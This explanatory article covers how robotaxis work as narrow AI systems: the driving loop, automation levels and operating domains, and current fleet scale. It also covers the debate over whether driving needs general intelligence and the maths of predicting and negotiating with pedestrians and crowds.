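# Robotaxis as narrow systems: how self-driving cars handle unfamiliar social situations

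## What a robotaxi is built to do

A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers with no human driver. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest robotaxi service in the United States. Tesla runs a newer one, and the Chinese internet company Baidu runs Apollo Go, mostly in China. The sensors, computers and software that drive the car make up its driving system, which regulators call an automated driving system, or ADS.

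An ordinary ride resembles a taxi ride with nobody in the driver's seat. The passenger enters a destination in a phone app, and an available car drives to the pickup point. On the way it waits at red lights, slows for someone stepping off the pavement and moves out around a delivery van. Near the destination it looks for a legal place to pull over, the passenger gets out, and the car drives off empty towards its next job. Most trips are short. Hubbard (2026), using the state regulator's data, reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that the average Waymo ride in California with a passenger aboard covered 4.25 miles in the third quarter of 2026.

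### The driving loop

Throughout the ride, the driving system repeats one cycle many times a second. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes the company's version. To see the steps, suppose a cyclist ahead of the car is approaching a parked van from behind.

The cycle starts with cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), each of which captures a partial picture of the street. The software combines these pictures over time and identifies objects such as a van, a bicycle with a rider, a kerb and a lane line. It then predicts how the objects will move. For example, the cyclist will probably swing out around the van in the next two seconds, but may brake behind it instead. The system uses these predictions to plan a path, which sets the car's position at each of the next few moments. Here the sensible path slows the car and lets the cyclist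 go first. A separate onboard program, the validation layer, checks the path before the car follows it. Finally, the computer sends commands to the steering, motor and brakes. The cycle then repeats, because everyone on the street has moved slightly.

Because the cycle repeats, the car can correct a wrong forecast at the next instant, provided it has left itself room. The system has to forecast only where the cyclist will go, so it doesn't need information about her mood or her reasons for being on that street. Human drivers also need only a good forecast of movement for most encounters in traffic.

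Waymo keeps an explicit list of objects that its software can check, and adds a model trained on images and text for rare scenes. Other developers favour an end-to-end system, a single neural network that turns sensor data directly into driving commands or a path.

### What the designers fix in advance

The driving system is given a goal: reach the passenger's destination safely and lawfully. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from an association of engineers that companies and regulators use, provides the usual definition of the driving task. The task includes steering, controlling speed, watching the road and responding to what happens there, planning manoeuvres, and making the vehicle noticeable with lights, horn, signals and gestures. It excludes deciding whether, when and where to travel, which is left to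 the passenger and a dispatcher.

The parts of the goal can still conflict. If a truck breaks down in a street with a solid centre line, for example, the car can wait behind it for an hour or cross the line when the way is clear. Human drivers make such choices by habit, but a robotaxi's engineers have to make them beforehand, in rules or in the examples from which the software learns.

The inputs are also few: sensor data, a map, the destination and a handful of passenger requests, such as a request to stop. The car can only steer, accelerate, brake, signal, sound its horn, play messages and call for remote assistance, in which a human gives advice that the driving system may reject. Nearly everything that looks like tact in a robotaxi, such as edging forward at a junction or hanging back for a hesitant pedestrian, comes from when it steers, accelerates and brakes. One item in SAE International's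 list is harder for a car with an empty front seat, because a robotaxi cannot wave people across the road as a human driver can.

### Levels of automation and the operating domain

SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels according to what the human and the car each do. At Level 0 a human does all the driving. At Level 1 the car handles either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it handles both, but the human watches the road throughout and remains the driver. A Level 3 system does all the driving under stated conditions, while a person stays ready to take over when alerted. At Level 4 nobody has to stay ready. If a part fails, or conditions change beyond what the designers allowed for, the system must bring the car to a "minimal risk condition" by itself. This is a stable stopped state, from a halt in the lane to a parking place off the road.

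A Level 4 system does all this only within its operating domain (in full, operational design domain, or ODD), which is the set of places, road types, weather and hours the manufacturer designed it for. A Level 5 car would not have that limit and could drive anywhere in its region of the world, in all road conditions that a typically skilled human driver could reasonably manage. SAE International accepts that a white-out snowstorm, a flooded road or glare ice might stop a Level 5 car, as they would stop a human driver. Today's robotaxis fit Level 4, and SAE International's examples of that level include a driverless ride-hailing car confined to a mapped area.

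A system's level records the role its manufacturer designed it for, not its intelligence or its performance in a test. SAE International notes that nobody can determine this role by observing the system. Driverless airport shuttles have met the definition of Level 4 for decades because they run on closed tracks where hardly anything can happen. A Level 3 feature that copes with mixed traffic on open roads in bad weather is much harder to engineer. A reader therefore learns little from "Level 4" without also knowing the operating domain.

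That domain has many variables, and the system works as intended only when all of them are within bounds, so a street that is inside the domain at noon can fall outside it when heavy rain starts. The company sets the boundaries, sometimes as much for business reasons as for technical ones, and can change them quickly. In late October 2026 Waymo announced nearly 250 square miles of new territory in five areas within a week, according to *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026). Three weeks later the domain shrank. Waymo had allowed its cars on freeways in five of its 13 operating areas, and after a ban in California it withdrew them from freeways in all five, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

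An operating domain cannot easily exclude people's behaviour. SAE International's examples include a freeway in fair weather, a military base by daylight at no more than 25 miles per hour, and a fixed truck route out of a seaport. These domains are defined by roads, places, hours and weather. An operator can keep its cars in the depot when snow is forecast, but it cannot predict a quarrel in the roadway or a street party that nobody registered with the city. Unfamiliar social situations therefore occur within the domain, even on streets the car has driven many times, and a Level 4 system has to handle them or stop safely.

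### Narrow systems and general intelligence

A narrow system is built for a single task or a small family of related tasks. General intelligence is the ability to solve new problems across many domains, as people do; in a machine, it is called artificial general intelligence (AGI). Researchers disagree about exactly where the line between the two falls, but a robotaxi is well on the narrow side. It can drive a passenger across San Francisco at rush hour, but it cannot help her draft a letter, which it was not designed to do.

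A system is narrow if it performs a small range of tasks, however well it performs them and however many situations they involve. A chess program is narrow and beats every human player. A Level 5 car would drive everywhere and face an enormous variety of situations, but it would still be narrow because it would do nothing except drive. A narrow system can also be built using a more general one. Waymo trained one component of its driving software using Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, and uses the result only for driving.

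Driving poses a problem for a narrow system because it takes place among people, who act for reasons that go beyond traffic. Whether the system can handle this depends largely on what is unfamiliar about the situation.

### Three ways for a situation to be unfamiliar

Engineers use "edge case" for a rare situation that the designers did not foresee or that their design handles badly, and "out-of-distribution" for a situation unlike those in a model's training data. Both terms cover problems that have little in common, and the following invented examples separate them.

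A robotaxi sometimes encounters something unfamiliar, such as a performer on tall stilts crossing the street in a costume with cardboard wings. His shape matches no pedestrian in the training data, and his stride is twice as long as any in it. The software may misclassify him, or it may classify him correctly but predict his next step badly. Both errors occur early in the driving loop, and training on more examples of oddly shaped people would probably reduce them.

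In other cases the system recognises every object but misses what they mean together. For example, a line of cars with headlights on follows a hearse slowly through a junction at midday, while people in dark clothes stand still on the pavement. A gap opens between two of the cars. The system may forecast every movement perfectly, and it could enter the gap without a collision, but a human driver would recognise a funeral procession and wait. The system lacks knowledge about people that positions and speeds do not contain, and more examples of cars and pedestrians would not obviously supply it.

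Other situations require something the car cannot do. Suppose two removal men have set a heavy sofa down in a narrow lane. One has hurt his back, and the other asks the driver to get out and take an end. Even if the software interprets the scene perfectly, including the words, the car can only wait, reverse out or call for a human. Better perception or reasoning would help it choose among these actions sooner, but would not add to them.

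A real encounter can combine these problems. Suppose a police officer in unusual rain gear waves a robotaxi through a red light and then shouts a question at it. Within a few seconds, the car has to recognize an unfamiliar shape, work out what the gesture means and answer the question. A report that the robotaxi "did not understand" the scene doesn't identify which of these tasks it failed, and each failure needs a different fix.

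### The present scale of service

How often robotaxis meet such situations depends on how much they drive. At the end of November 2026, Waymo recalled what appears to be its entire fleet, 4,488 vehicles, to correct software faults (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Counts of the places it serves vary with how people draw the boundaries. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counts 14 cities, while Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat*, counts 13 metropolitan areas. The fleet is spread unevenly among them. Bloomberg estimates cited by Herger put more than 1,200 cars in the San Francisco area and more than 900 in Los Angeles at the start of September, compared with a few dozen in Denver.

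California has the best data on actual robotaxi use because its regulator publishes ride counts. Hubbard reports that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. Its cars drove 33.3 million miles in the state in the third quarter, 47.9% of them with no rider aboard.

On 17 November Tesla had 1,507 driverless vehicles registered in Texas to Waymo's 1,321, according to IT之家's *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026), a Chinese technology report, which adds that a registered car may not yet carry passengers. But Waymo drives about seven times as many miles a week nationally, as Lambert (2026) calculated in October in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*. In early December Tesla announced a total of 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not establish whether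 that included driving under human supervision. Even if it did not, the total is less than a third of what Waymo drove in California in one quarter.

Baidu reports a presence in 30 cities worldwide and about 34 million kilometres (21 million miles) of automated driving in the third quarter, according to company results cited in 杨's *百度Q3财报* (2026). Some of those cities are only at the testing stage, according to *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. In Wuhan, long its showcase, Baidu stopped taking paying passengers after many of its cars stalled at the end of March, and it has only partly resumed service. Amazon's Zoox and the Chinese companies Pony.ai and WeRide also run driverless cars.

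Waymo wants 8,000 vehicles by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to a report by the news site Semafor, relayed in Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*. The 2026 target looks out of reach, given that the recall covered 4,488 cars. But rare events are already routine for a fleet of the present size. Something that happens once in a million miles would have happened to Waymo about 33 times in California between July and September. Engineers use the term "long tail" for the many kinds of event that are each rare but together common, and a fleet of this size meets some of them every day.

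## Does driving need general intelligence?

Researchers have argued for years over whether a narrow system can drive well among people. They often talk past one another, because some have in mind a taxi service in a mapped city with human helpers on call, and others a car that goes anywhere without help. Much of the disagreement comes down to this argument:

1. The driving system has training and equipment only for driving.
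2. Some situations on the road demand a wider understanding than this training supplies, or actions that the car cannot perform.
3. No system can use understanding, or perform actions, that it lacks.
4. So the driving system must avoid such situations, stop when it meets them, or borrow a human's judgement.

Nobody disputes that a system can't use what it lacks. The other two premises, about the car's equipment and its training, are empirical. Anyone can see that a car has no hands and cannot lift a sofa. The premise about training is less clear-cut than it used to be, because Waymo used the general-purpose model Gemini to train one component, which presumably gained some general knowledge from it.

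It is harder to say how much wider understanding driving requires, and easy to overestimate it by asking what a human driver would think. A human driver waits for a funeral procession because she knows what a funeral is. A model trained on a thousand processions might learn to wait for slow lines of cars with their headlights on, without having any concept of a funeral. It would handle a procession correctly only if it looked like the ones in the training data.

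This conclusion describes what a safe system would do, but a real one may fail to detect anything unusual and drive on. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) describes a possible case. In November 2025, a delivery driver was moving a nine-foot load at the back of a truck on Brooks's steep street in San Francisco, and the load stuck out past the truck's side. An empty Waymo came down the hill and started to squeeze past. Brooks walked straight at it until it backed off, and it tried twice more. Then it stood still for a while, turned uphill and left. Brooks infers that a remote human had pointed it the right way. He thinks any human driver would have worked out that the truck was going to leave uphill, and would have turned round. This is one anecdote, and nobody knows whether the car would have stopped by itself, but Brooks supplied some of the judgement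 it needed by standing in its way.

The argument implies only that a car run by a narrow system needs a fallback for some situations, not that driving requires general intelligence. It doesn't establish how many such situations there are.

### From slow cars to distant AGI

Brooks's *AGI Has Been Delayed* (May 2019) used driving to estimate when AGI might arrive. People can drive, so anything with human-level general intelligence could too, but a car that drives itself need not have general intelligence. Driving is therefore a lower bound on human-level intelligence, and Brooks thinks a very low one, so AGI cannot arrive before machines can drive. Chris Urmson, a former leader of Google's self-driving project, expected driverless cars to spread onto the roads over the next 30 to 50 years, and Brooks concluded from this that AGI was at least that far off.

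One reader took Brooks to mean that the lack of AGI was holding back self-driving cars, but Brooks replied that he had not said that. Another reader thought fully autonomous cars would need almost complete AGI, and Brooks replied that he was "not so sure".

His logic holds if AGI includes the ability to drive, but the date has weaker support. A commenter found interviews in which Urmson expected small deployments within five years, then a phase-in over 30 to 50 years. On that reading, the longer period reflects how slowly a society replaces its cars and is little evidence of when a machine could first drive. Brooks replied that Urmson had meant Level 5, a car that can drive without being limited to particular places or conditions.

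Brooks's forecasts have had mixed results. Elon Musk promised a million Tesla robotaxis by the end of 2020; Brooks correctly predicted zero. But in 2018 he also predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pickup and destination before 2032. By January 2025 he granted that Waymo's service in San Francisco "looks and feels like this". He withheld full credit because remote humans help the cars, which he considers short of Level 4. SAE International's standard does allow remote advice to a driverless car, as long as the system itself does the driving. By the summer of 2026, Brooks had relaxed the test and agreed to count services with remote helpers, as he wrote in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. At the start of that year, he noted that no company claimed to have reached Level 5.

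In *If AGI is imminent, why can't I hail a robotaxi?* (December 2023), Yarrow Bouchard thought driving was narrow enough not to need AGI, so Level 5 should be achieved early on the way from AI that plays video games to AI that does nearly everything. Bouchard then asked how likely it is that nobody would have built a Level 5 car by 2023 if AGI were coming by 2035. If that is unlikely, the lack of Level 5 cars is evidence against AGI by 2035.

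The strength of that evidence can be worked out with Bayes' rule. Let $A$ stand for AGI by 2035 and $L$ for the absence of Level 5 cars in 2023:

$$\frac{P(A\mid L)}{P(\text{not }A\mid L)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(\text{not }A)}\times\frac{P(L\mid A)}{P(L\mid \text{not }A)}$$

The last denominator is probably close to 1, because a world in which AGI comes late is probably one without Level 5 cars in 2023. The result therefore depends almost entirely on $P(L\mid A)$. Someone who starts at 50% ends up at 17% if she sets it at 0.2. If she sets it at 0.9, she ends up at 47% and has learned almost nothing. One commenter on Bouchard's post argued in effect for a high value, because neural networks had been a minor area of AI research twelve years earlier, in 2011, and another twelve years would leave time for a new subfield to grow from almost nothing. Others objected that people in San Francisco, Phoenix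 and several Chinese cities could already hail a robotaxi, but those were Level 4 cars and Bouchard had asked about Level 5.

Bouchard returned to the subject in late 2025 with *Self-driving cars aren't nearly a solved problem*, which argues that Waymo's fleet would be larger if the problem were solved. Waymo had about 2,000 commercial cars that August, although in 2018 it had announced deals with Jaguar and Chrysler for up to 82,000 in total. General Motors had closed its robotaxi company Cruise in December 2024, and Uber, Lyft and Apple had abandoned their own projects. Waymo's fleet has since more than doubled, to the 4,488 cars recalled in November 2026, which somewhat weakens the argument from fleet size.

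A bigger problem with Bouchard's inference is that it assumes AI masters the tasks people find easier first. General-purpose models have progressed much further in programming and mathematics than cars have towards driving everywhere, though far more people can drive than can prove a theorem. If difficulty for people is such a poor predictor of the order in which AI masters tasks, we can infer little about when AGI will arrive from the late arrival of Level 5 cars.

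### Edge cases without end

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects to narrow systems more directly. His article *Face it, self-driving cars still haven’t earned their stripes*, published in August 2023, days after California let Cruise and Waymo run at all hours across San Francisco, argued that edge cases never run out. A learned system does well when the street resembles its training data, but there will always be streets that don't. In 2016 he had given the example of a parade. A person who has seen few parades can still reason that there are a lot of people about, and stop and wait. A car may fail to interpret the mass of people because it fits none of the car's categories for individuals. Marcus had new examples from the week after California's decision, when a driverless car got stuck in concrete and about ten others stalled in a busy street after losing contact with their control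 centre.

Marcus is surely right that nobody can write a complete list of edge cases. It doesn't follow that the cars must fail too often. Suppose a situation of kind $i$ turns up with probability $p_i$ per mile, and the car's handling of it does harm $h_i$ on average. The expected harm per mile is then

$$H=\sum_i p_i h_i$$

and this sum can be small even if the list never ends. The remaining kinds may be very rare, or the car may fail at them cheaply, for instance by pulling over. A car stuck in concrete is embarrassing, but it scores low on harm. To show that narrow cars cannot work, Marcus would need the further claim that the sum stays too large, and only driving data can settle that.

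Marcus had also complained that Waymo ran only in a few very well-mapped cities with mostly good weather, so he considered the generality of its approach "very much still in question". Waymo has since spread to more cities, including snowy Denver, where its fleet is small, but it still depends on maps. In *Rethinking “driverless cars”*, Marcus predicted that transformers, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, would not take humans out of the loop. That has held so far, since remote staff still give Waymo's cars advice. He also draws Bouchard's conclusion that hopes of AGI soon are unrealistic if more than $100 billion has not bought true self-driving, and this argument has the same weakness.

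Most of Marcus's examples arise by chance. *Is full self-driving an AGI-complete problem?*, an online post written after Tesla announced its humanoid robot Optimus in 2021, adds examples of people who mean harm. They might box the car in and force it off the road, throw paint over its cameras, or dress as road workers to get at its cargo. The post also lists sinkholes, landslides and crumbling road edges. It suggests that a car that only follows rules would do worse than a human in such conditions, and raises the question of whether better driving in ordinary traffic would make up for that.

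A commenter replied that humans don't handle these situations especially well either, and asked what a driver is supposed to do about a person who blocks the road on purpose. The reply is reasonable for that example, since a Level 5 car only has to manage what a typically skilled human driver could, but it is less convincing for an ambush. A gang blocking the road has to consider that a human driver may decide to keep going, whereas everyone knows that a robotaxi will stop. Another commenter on the post expected criminals to exploit this difference, perhaps with cardboard figures in place of people.

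According to a woman who grew up in Karachi, drivers there waiting at a red light on a quiet street pull away if a motorcycle tries to stop beside them, because they fear being mugged. Engineers could program a car to do this once someone told them about the custom, but a car that had to work it out unaided would need some knowledge of robbery.

Another commenter pointed out that a car makes only the kinds of decision that humans make in a few seconds, so it can do without many of the abilities an AGI would have. This is a good reason to think that driving doesn't need long chains of reasoning, such as those in a legal brief, but it doesn't show that driving needs little knowledge. A driver may take only a second to become suspicious of a man in a high-visibility vest who has no cones, truck or colleagues, but she draws on decades of living among people.

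### What LeCun said

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thought it "entirely possible" to have Level 5 cars without common sense, but "you're going to have to engineer the hell out of it", as quoted in ZDNET's *Most of today's AI approaches will never lead to true intelligence* (September 2022). This supports reports that he said today's methods can produce self-driving cars, given enough engineering. Other people report that he thinks reliable driving basically needs AGI.

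He meant mapping the entire world, collecting data on as many strange situations as possible, and writing special behaviour for those that the learned part of the system still handles badly. The result might be reliable enough to deploy, though somewhat brittle. He expected a better car to come later, one that would first learn how the world works by watching things move around and then use that knowledge to learn to drive. This car would have some common sense, but LeCun added that it need not be at the human level. So neither car requires AGI. The second report probably misreads his preference for the better car as a claim that no other car could work.

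LeCun bases his main argument for the better car on the history of computer vision and speech recognition. Until 2012, computer vision relied on features that engineers designed by hand, with a thin layer of learning on top. Networks that learned the whole task from data then made that work obsolete, and the same happened in speech recognition. LeCun told ZDNET that engineers working on self-driving cars plot how much the car improves each time they double the training data, and see that they will never reach the required standard, which he gave as less than one fatal accident every 200 million kilometres.

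LeCun often compares self-driving cars with teenage drivers. In a talk reported by Columbia Engineering, he said that any 17-year-old can learn to drive with 20 hours of practice, while existing autonomous vehicles "cheat". The comparison leaves out the teenager's 17 years of seeing and moving, but that experience supports his argument, because he wants machines to have the equivalent.

He also predicted that the engineered approach would win in the short term, and Waymo's growth fits that, but the two approaches have since become more alike. Waymo has moved from many specialised models to fewer, larger ones, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Tesla, Wayve and Waabi have gone further, with end-to-end systems that they describe as capable of humanlike reasoning. Waymo maintains that such systems are not safe enough on their own.

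### Reliability and the price of mistakes

Driving may be slow to automate for a reason that has little to do with intelligence. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving AI from 2017 to 2022, uses the history of self-driving as a case study for AI in general. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an October 2025 interview with podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he recalled that an early Waymo drove him around Palo Alto perfectly in about 2014, and that he thought the product was very close.

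Karpathy explains the long wait that followed as a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has one nine, 99% is two, and 99.9% is three. Each added nine cuts the failure rate tenfold and takes about the same amount of work. Tesla got through two or three nines in his five years there.

LeCun's standard can be used to estimate how long the march takes. The average Waymo trip in California covers 4.25 miles, so 200 million kilometres is about 29 million trips. A car that completes all but one of those trips without a fatal accident has about seven and a half nines. At two years per nine, roughly the rate Karpathy remembers, a car that starts with one nine would need another 13 years. The calculation is crude, because failures in a demonstration are mostly much milder than fatal accidents, but it shows how a system that looks finished can still need more than a decade of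 work.

This explanation doesn't involve general intelligence, but the later nines of reliability might require it. The early nines come from keeping in lane and seeing pedestrians, and the later ones come increasingly from handling parades and people posing as road workers. If those situations need a different kind of ability, the later nines will take more work than the early ones, and Karpathy's rule of thumb will fail in the same cases where Marcus expects trouble.

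Karpathy did not think the job was nearly done. He called the deployments minimal and said that companies had moved the human driver "to somewhere where you can't see them", in passages that Bouchard's later essay quotes. He expected Tesla's strategy to scale better than Waymo's, though he admitted that he didn't know the specifics of Waymo's system. A year later Waymo was still driving far more miles than Tesla, but that does not settle which strategy will scale better.

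Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, went further in the summer of 2023 and argued that AGI is easier to build than robotaxis. He defined AGI as a program that could replace any human remote worker and outdo the best of them at every important task, and robotaxis as a service giving at least a million ordinary taxi rides a day without a human watching and ready to take over.

One of Kokotajlo's reasons was hardware. A chatbot runs in a data centre on as many chips as its owner will pay for, whereas a car has to carry its computer. He estimated that a neural network ten times larger would add tens of thousands of dollars to the price of a Tesla and cut its range by 6%. His other reason was the harm a mistake can do. An AI office worker can apologise for a badly worded message, but a robotaxi's mistake may kill someone, and regulators treat robotaxis accordingly. Kokotajlo acknowledged that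 AGI needs many more skills than driving does, and that some of them are probably harder, but argued that AI might automate AI research first, after which its owners would probably choose to build AGI before robotaxis. He called the piece a hot take, and after reading the comments he conceded that robotaxis were progressing faster than he had thought.

By late 2026 neither side of his race had finished. Waymo was giving about 51,000 rides a day in California in September, and still well under a million a day nationally. The hardware argument looks weaker now that thousands of cars drive with no one at the wheel, using onboard computers. The argument about the harm mistakes cause has held up better. Together with Karpathy's nines, it explains how a narrow task can take longer to finish than a broad one, which weakens the inference from slow progress on self-driving cars to distant AGI. Brooks's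 lower bound also doesn't apply to Kokotajlo's definition, because an AI that can do all remote work doesn't have to be able to drive, though presumably it could help design a car that does.

### When is driving "AGI-complete"?

The term "AGI-complete" is modeled on "NP-complete" from computer science. A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to a class called NP and every other problem in that class can be efficiently translated into it, so a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for solving them all. By analogy, a machine that solved an AGI-complete problem could also solve everything else that people can. Nobody has worked out such translations for driving, and driving is almost certainly not AGI-complete in this strict sense, because a car that could handle any situation on the road would still not be able to write a legal brief.

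People who use the term usually mean, more loosely, that only a generally intelligent driver could handle some driving situations. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun insists that human intelligence is "not general at all" but specialised for what helped the species survive. If he is right, human drivers don't have general intelligence either, and the sensible question is whether a car needs something like the breadth of human knowledge.

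The answer depends on what the car may do when it is stuck. Say that its software meets a situation it cannot resolve $u$ times per mile, and that in a share $s$ of these, stopping or asking a human leads to an acceptable result. Failures per mile are then

$$f=u(1-s)$$

Suppose, for illustration, that the car meets such a situation once in 10,000 miles and the public will accept one failure in a million miles. For a Level 4 car with remote help, stopping and asking must then work 99 times out of 100. The software only has to detect that something is wrong, wait safely and pass the question to a person, who supplies the general intelligence needed to understand the parade. The operator can also lower $u$ by keeping its cars away from difficult roads. Driving in this form is not AGI-complete, even in the loose sense.

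Without human help, the Level 4 car can only stop, which is fine beside a parade but a failure in front of a fire engine. A Level 5 car without help has an even harder task, because it has no smaller operating domain to retreat to and its stops count as successes only where a competent human would also have stopped. If such occasions are rare, the software has to reduce $u$ itself about a hundredfold by resolving nearly all the parades, ambushes and local customs on its own. The case for humanlike breadth is strongest here. LeCun would still bet on brute engineering, and nobody has yet shown whether he is right.

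The answer also depends on how reliable the car must be. Waymo completed about 1.5 million driverless rides in California in September 2026. If one ride in ten had gone wrong, there would have been about 153,000 failures that month. Most would probably have had ordinary causes that more data and better sensors could fix. At a rate of one in 100,000, there would have been 15 failures, and a larger share of them would have involved something strange.

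Whether driving needs general intelligence also depends on the standard the car must meet. A robotaxi never drives drunk or looks at a phone, so it might have fewer crashes than the average human even if it handles parades badly. A narrow system could meet a standard based on average crash rates. But if people demand that the car never do worse than a sensible human in any situation, it would need almost all the knowledge a sensible human has.

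Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov, asked about Level 5 in June 2025, declined to give a date. He said the real challenge was building confidence that the technology could reliably manage any situation in any condition, according to the answer reproduced in Bouchard's essay. Raj Rajkumar, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, said on a WSJ expert panel that full automation everywhere might never be possible, but that more limited and very useful systems would come sooner. These limited systems are now on the road, and they rely on people for some of what they can't do. Brooks expects that how often they need human intervention will determine whether they make money.

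## Predicting and negotiating with other road users

On a busy street, a robotaxi may pass a dozen people a minute whose next move matters, and it has no time to ask a remote human about each one. The driving system has to forecast what they might do and choose a path that is acceptable across those forecasts. Much of the difficulty is that these people are also watching the car and adjusting to it.

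### Several futures at once

Prediction starts from tracks, which record where each person and vehicle has been over the last second or more. The software combines the tracks with the map, the traffic lights and sometimes details such as which way a pedestrian is facing. It then produces a few possible paths for each road user over the next several seconds and gives each a probability.

A single best guess can be worse than useless. Take the earlier example of the cyclist approaching a parked van, who will either swing out or brake. A model whose training rewards a small average error, and which may offer only one path, tends to split the difference and forecast half a swerve, straight into the back of the van. That is the one thing she will almost certainly not do. Engineers avoid this by writing the future path $y$ as a mixture:

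$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_k \pi_k\,p_k(y\mid x)$$

Here $x$ is everything the system has observed, $\pi_k$ is the probability of the $k$-th kind of future (such as swinging out), and $p_k$ describes how the exact path may vary within that kind.

Training examples for such a model are easy to collect because nobody has to label them, since the next few seconds of each recording show what the cyclist did. But a recording shows only one of the things she might have done, and few recordings contain unusual behaviour. The model's probabilities are therefore least reliable for rare events, which can matter most when the car chooses its path.

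### Choosing by expected cost

Suppose the car can follow any of several paths $\tau$, and let $C(\tau,k)$ be the cost of following path $\tau$ if future $k$ happens. The cost puts danger, discomfort, delay and broken traffic rules on a single scale. A planner that minimises expected cost picks

$$\tau^*=\arg\min_\tau\sum_k P(k)\,C(\tau,k)$$

For example, a pedestrian is standing at the kerb where there is no marked crossing. She may cross, wait, or wave the car on. The car can keep its speed, slow to walking pace, or stop. The numbers below are invented, and one unit of penalty is roughly as bad as a one-second delay.

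| Car's move | She crosses (30%) | She waits (50%) | She waves the car on (20%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 300 |
| Slow down | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2.9 |
| Stop | 1 | 8 | 10 | 6.3 |

If a self-driving car predicts a 30% chance that a pedestrian will cross in front of it, slowing down is the best choice overall. Keeping speed is fine if she stays where she is, but the car could hit her if she crosses. Stopping is best if she crosses, but if she doesn't, she and the car may each end up waiting for the other to move.

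With these costs, the car should keep its speed only if the chance of her crossing is below about 0.2%. Models that estimate the chance at 0.1% and 1% would perform almost equally well in most tests, but the car would drive past her with the first and slow down with the second. Slowing also gives the system time to see whether she steps off the kerb or lifts her hand, and to plan again, which the example leaves out. If she does wave, the software has to recognise the gesture and treat it as evidence that she will stay put. A police officer's hand signals are harder to handle because they are orders.

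### Forecasts that depend on the car

The table uses a 30% chance that the pedestrian will cross, no matter what the car does. But real pedestrians look at the car first. They are more likely to cross if it slows, and they probably will if it stops. The planner should therefore use $P(k\mid\tau)$, the probability of each future given the car's path.

Suppose she crosses 5% of the time if the car keeps its speed. If it slows, she crosses 50% of the time, waits 40% and waves it on 10%. If it stops, she crosses 90% of the time, waits 5% and waves it on 5%. With the same costs as before, the expected cost is now 50 for keeping speed, 3.5 for slowing and 1.8 for stopping. Stopping is now the best choice because it usually leads her to cross at once, so the car can soon drive on. A planner using fixed forecasts would have slowed down, leaving it unclear who should go first.

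Engineers cannot fully separate prediction from planning, because the car's plan depends on what other road users are predicted to do, and their movements depend partly on what the car does. One solution is to forecast people's responses to each path the car might take separately. Another is to predict the movements of everyone, including the car, together.

Conditional forecasts can favor pushy driving. A model might learn from recordings that people almost never step out in front of a car that holds its speed. If it puts that chance at 0.1%, the expected penalty for keeping speed falls to 1, and the car drives past the pedestrian every time. The forecast may be accurate, since people do jump back from pushy drivers. Even with better predictions, designers still have to decide how far a car may rely on others to get out of its way.

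A car can also influence people more politely. In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (2016), Sadigh and colleagues gave a simulated car a model of how a human driver would respond to its movements. When its goal was to get the human to go first at a four-way junction, the car backed up slightly. The planner identified this as an effective move, although nobody had programmed it as a signal.

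### Joint prediction

Predicting each road user's movements separately causes errors even before the robotaxi's own path is considered. Suppose two drivers approach a gap between parked cars that is wide enough for one, and each goes first about half the time. A system that treats the two forecasts as independent multiplies their probabilities, giving a 25% chance that both go and a 25% chance that both wait. In reality, one driver nearly always goes while the other waits. Joint prediction assigns probabilities to combinations of movements, so it can correctly give a collision in the gap a low probability.

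Ten road users with three possible futures each have 59,049 joint futures, most of them absurd, so researchers have looked for ways to generate only the plausible ones. *MotionLM* (2023), by Seff and colleagues at Waymo, borrowed a method from language models. It broke movement into small steps, comparable to words in a sentence, and used a network to choose the next step for all the interacting road users based on their previous steps. If one car starts to move into a gap, another car's next step can reflect that.

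### The freezing robot

In *Unfreezing the Robot* (2010), Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause showed that a robot can have trouble moving through a crowd if it ignores how people react to it. If a robot crossing a crowded hall forecasts each person's path separately, the range of places where each person might be widens the further ahead it looks. These ranges soon cover the whole hall, and every way forward appears to risk a collision, so the robot stands still or makes pointless detours.

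An obvious remedy is to forecast each person more precisely. Trautman and Krause argued that this would not be enough, because in a dense crowd even perfect forecasts of separate paths can leave no gap for the robot. People get through such crowds because others make room for them. The robot must therefore expect some cooperation. Their model joins the paths of the robot, $f_R$, and of the $n$ people around it:

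$$p(f_R,f_1,\dots,f_n\mid z)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\psi(f_R,f_1,\dots,f_n)\prod_{i}p(f_i\mid z)$$

The product combines the separate forecasts for the robot and each person, based on the observations $z$. The function $\psi$ is close to zero whenever two paths come too near each other, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. In the most probable combinations of paths, everybody moves aside a little, and the robot follows its own path from the best combination.

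Trautman, Krause and two colleagues later tested the idea in 488 runs with a real robot in a university cafeteria. At densities of about 0.8 people per square metre, an extended version of the cooperative model performed about as well as a human steering the robot remotely. A planner without cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. So a planner that ignores cooperation can be both slower and more dangerous, even if it seems more cautious.

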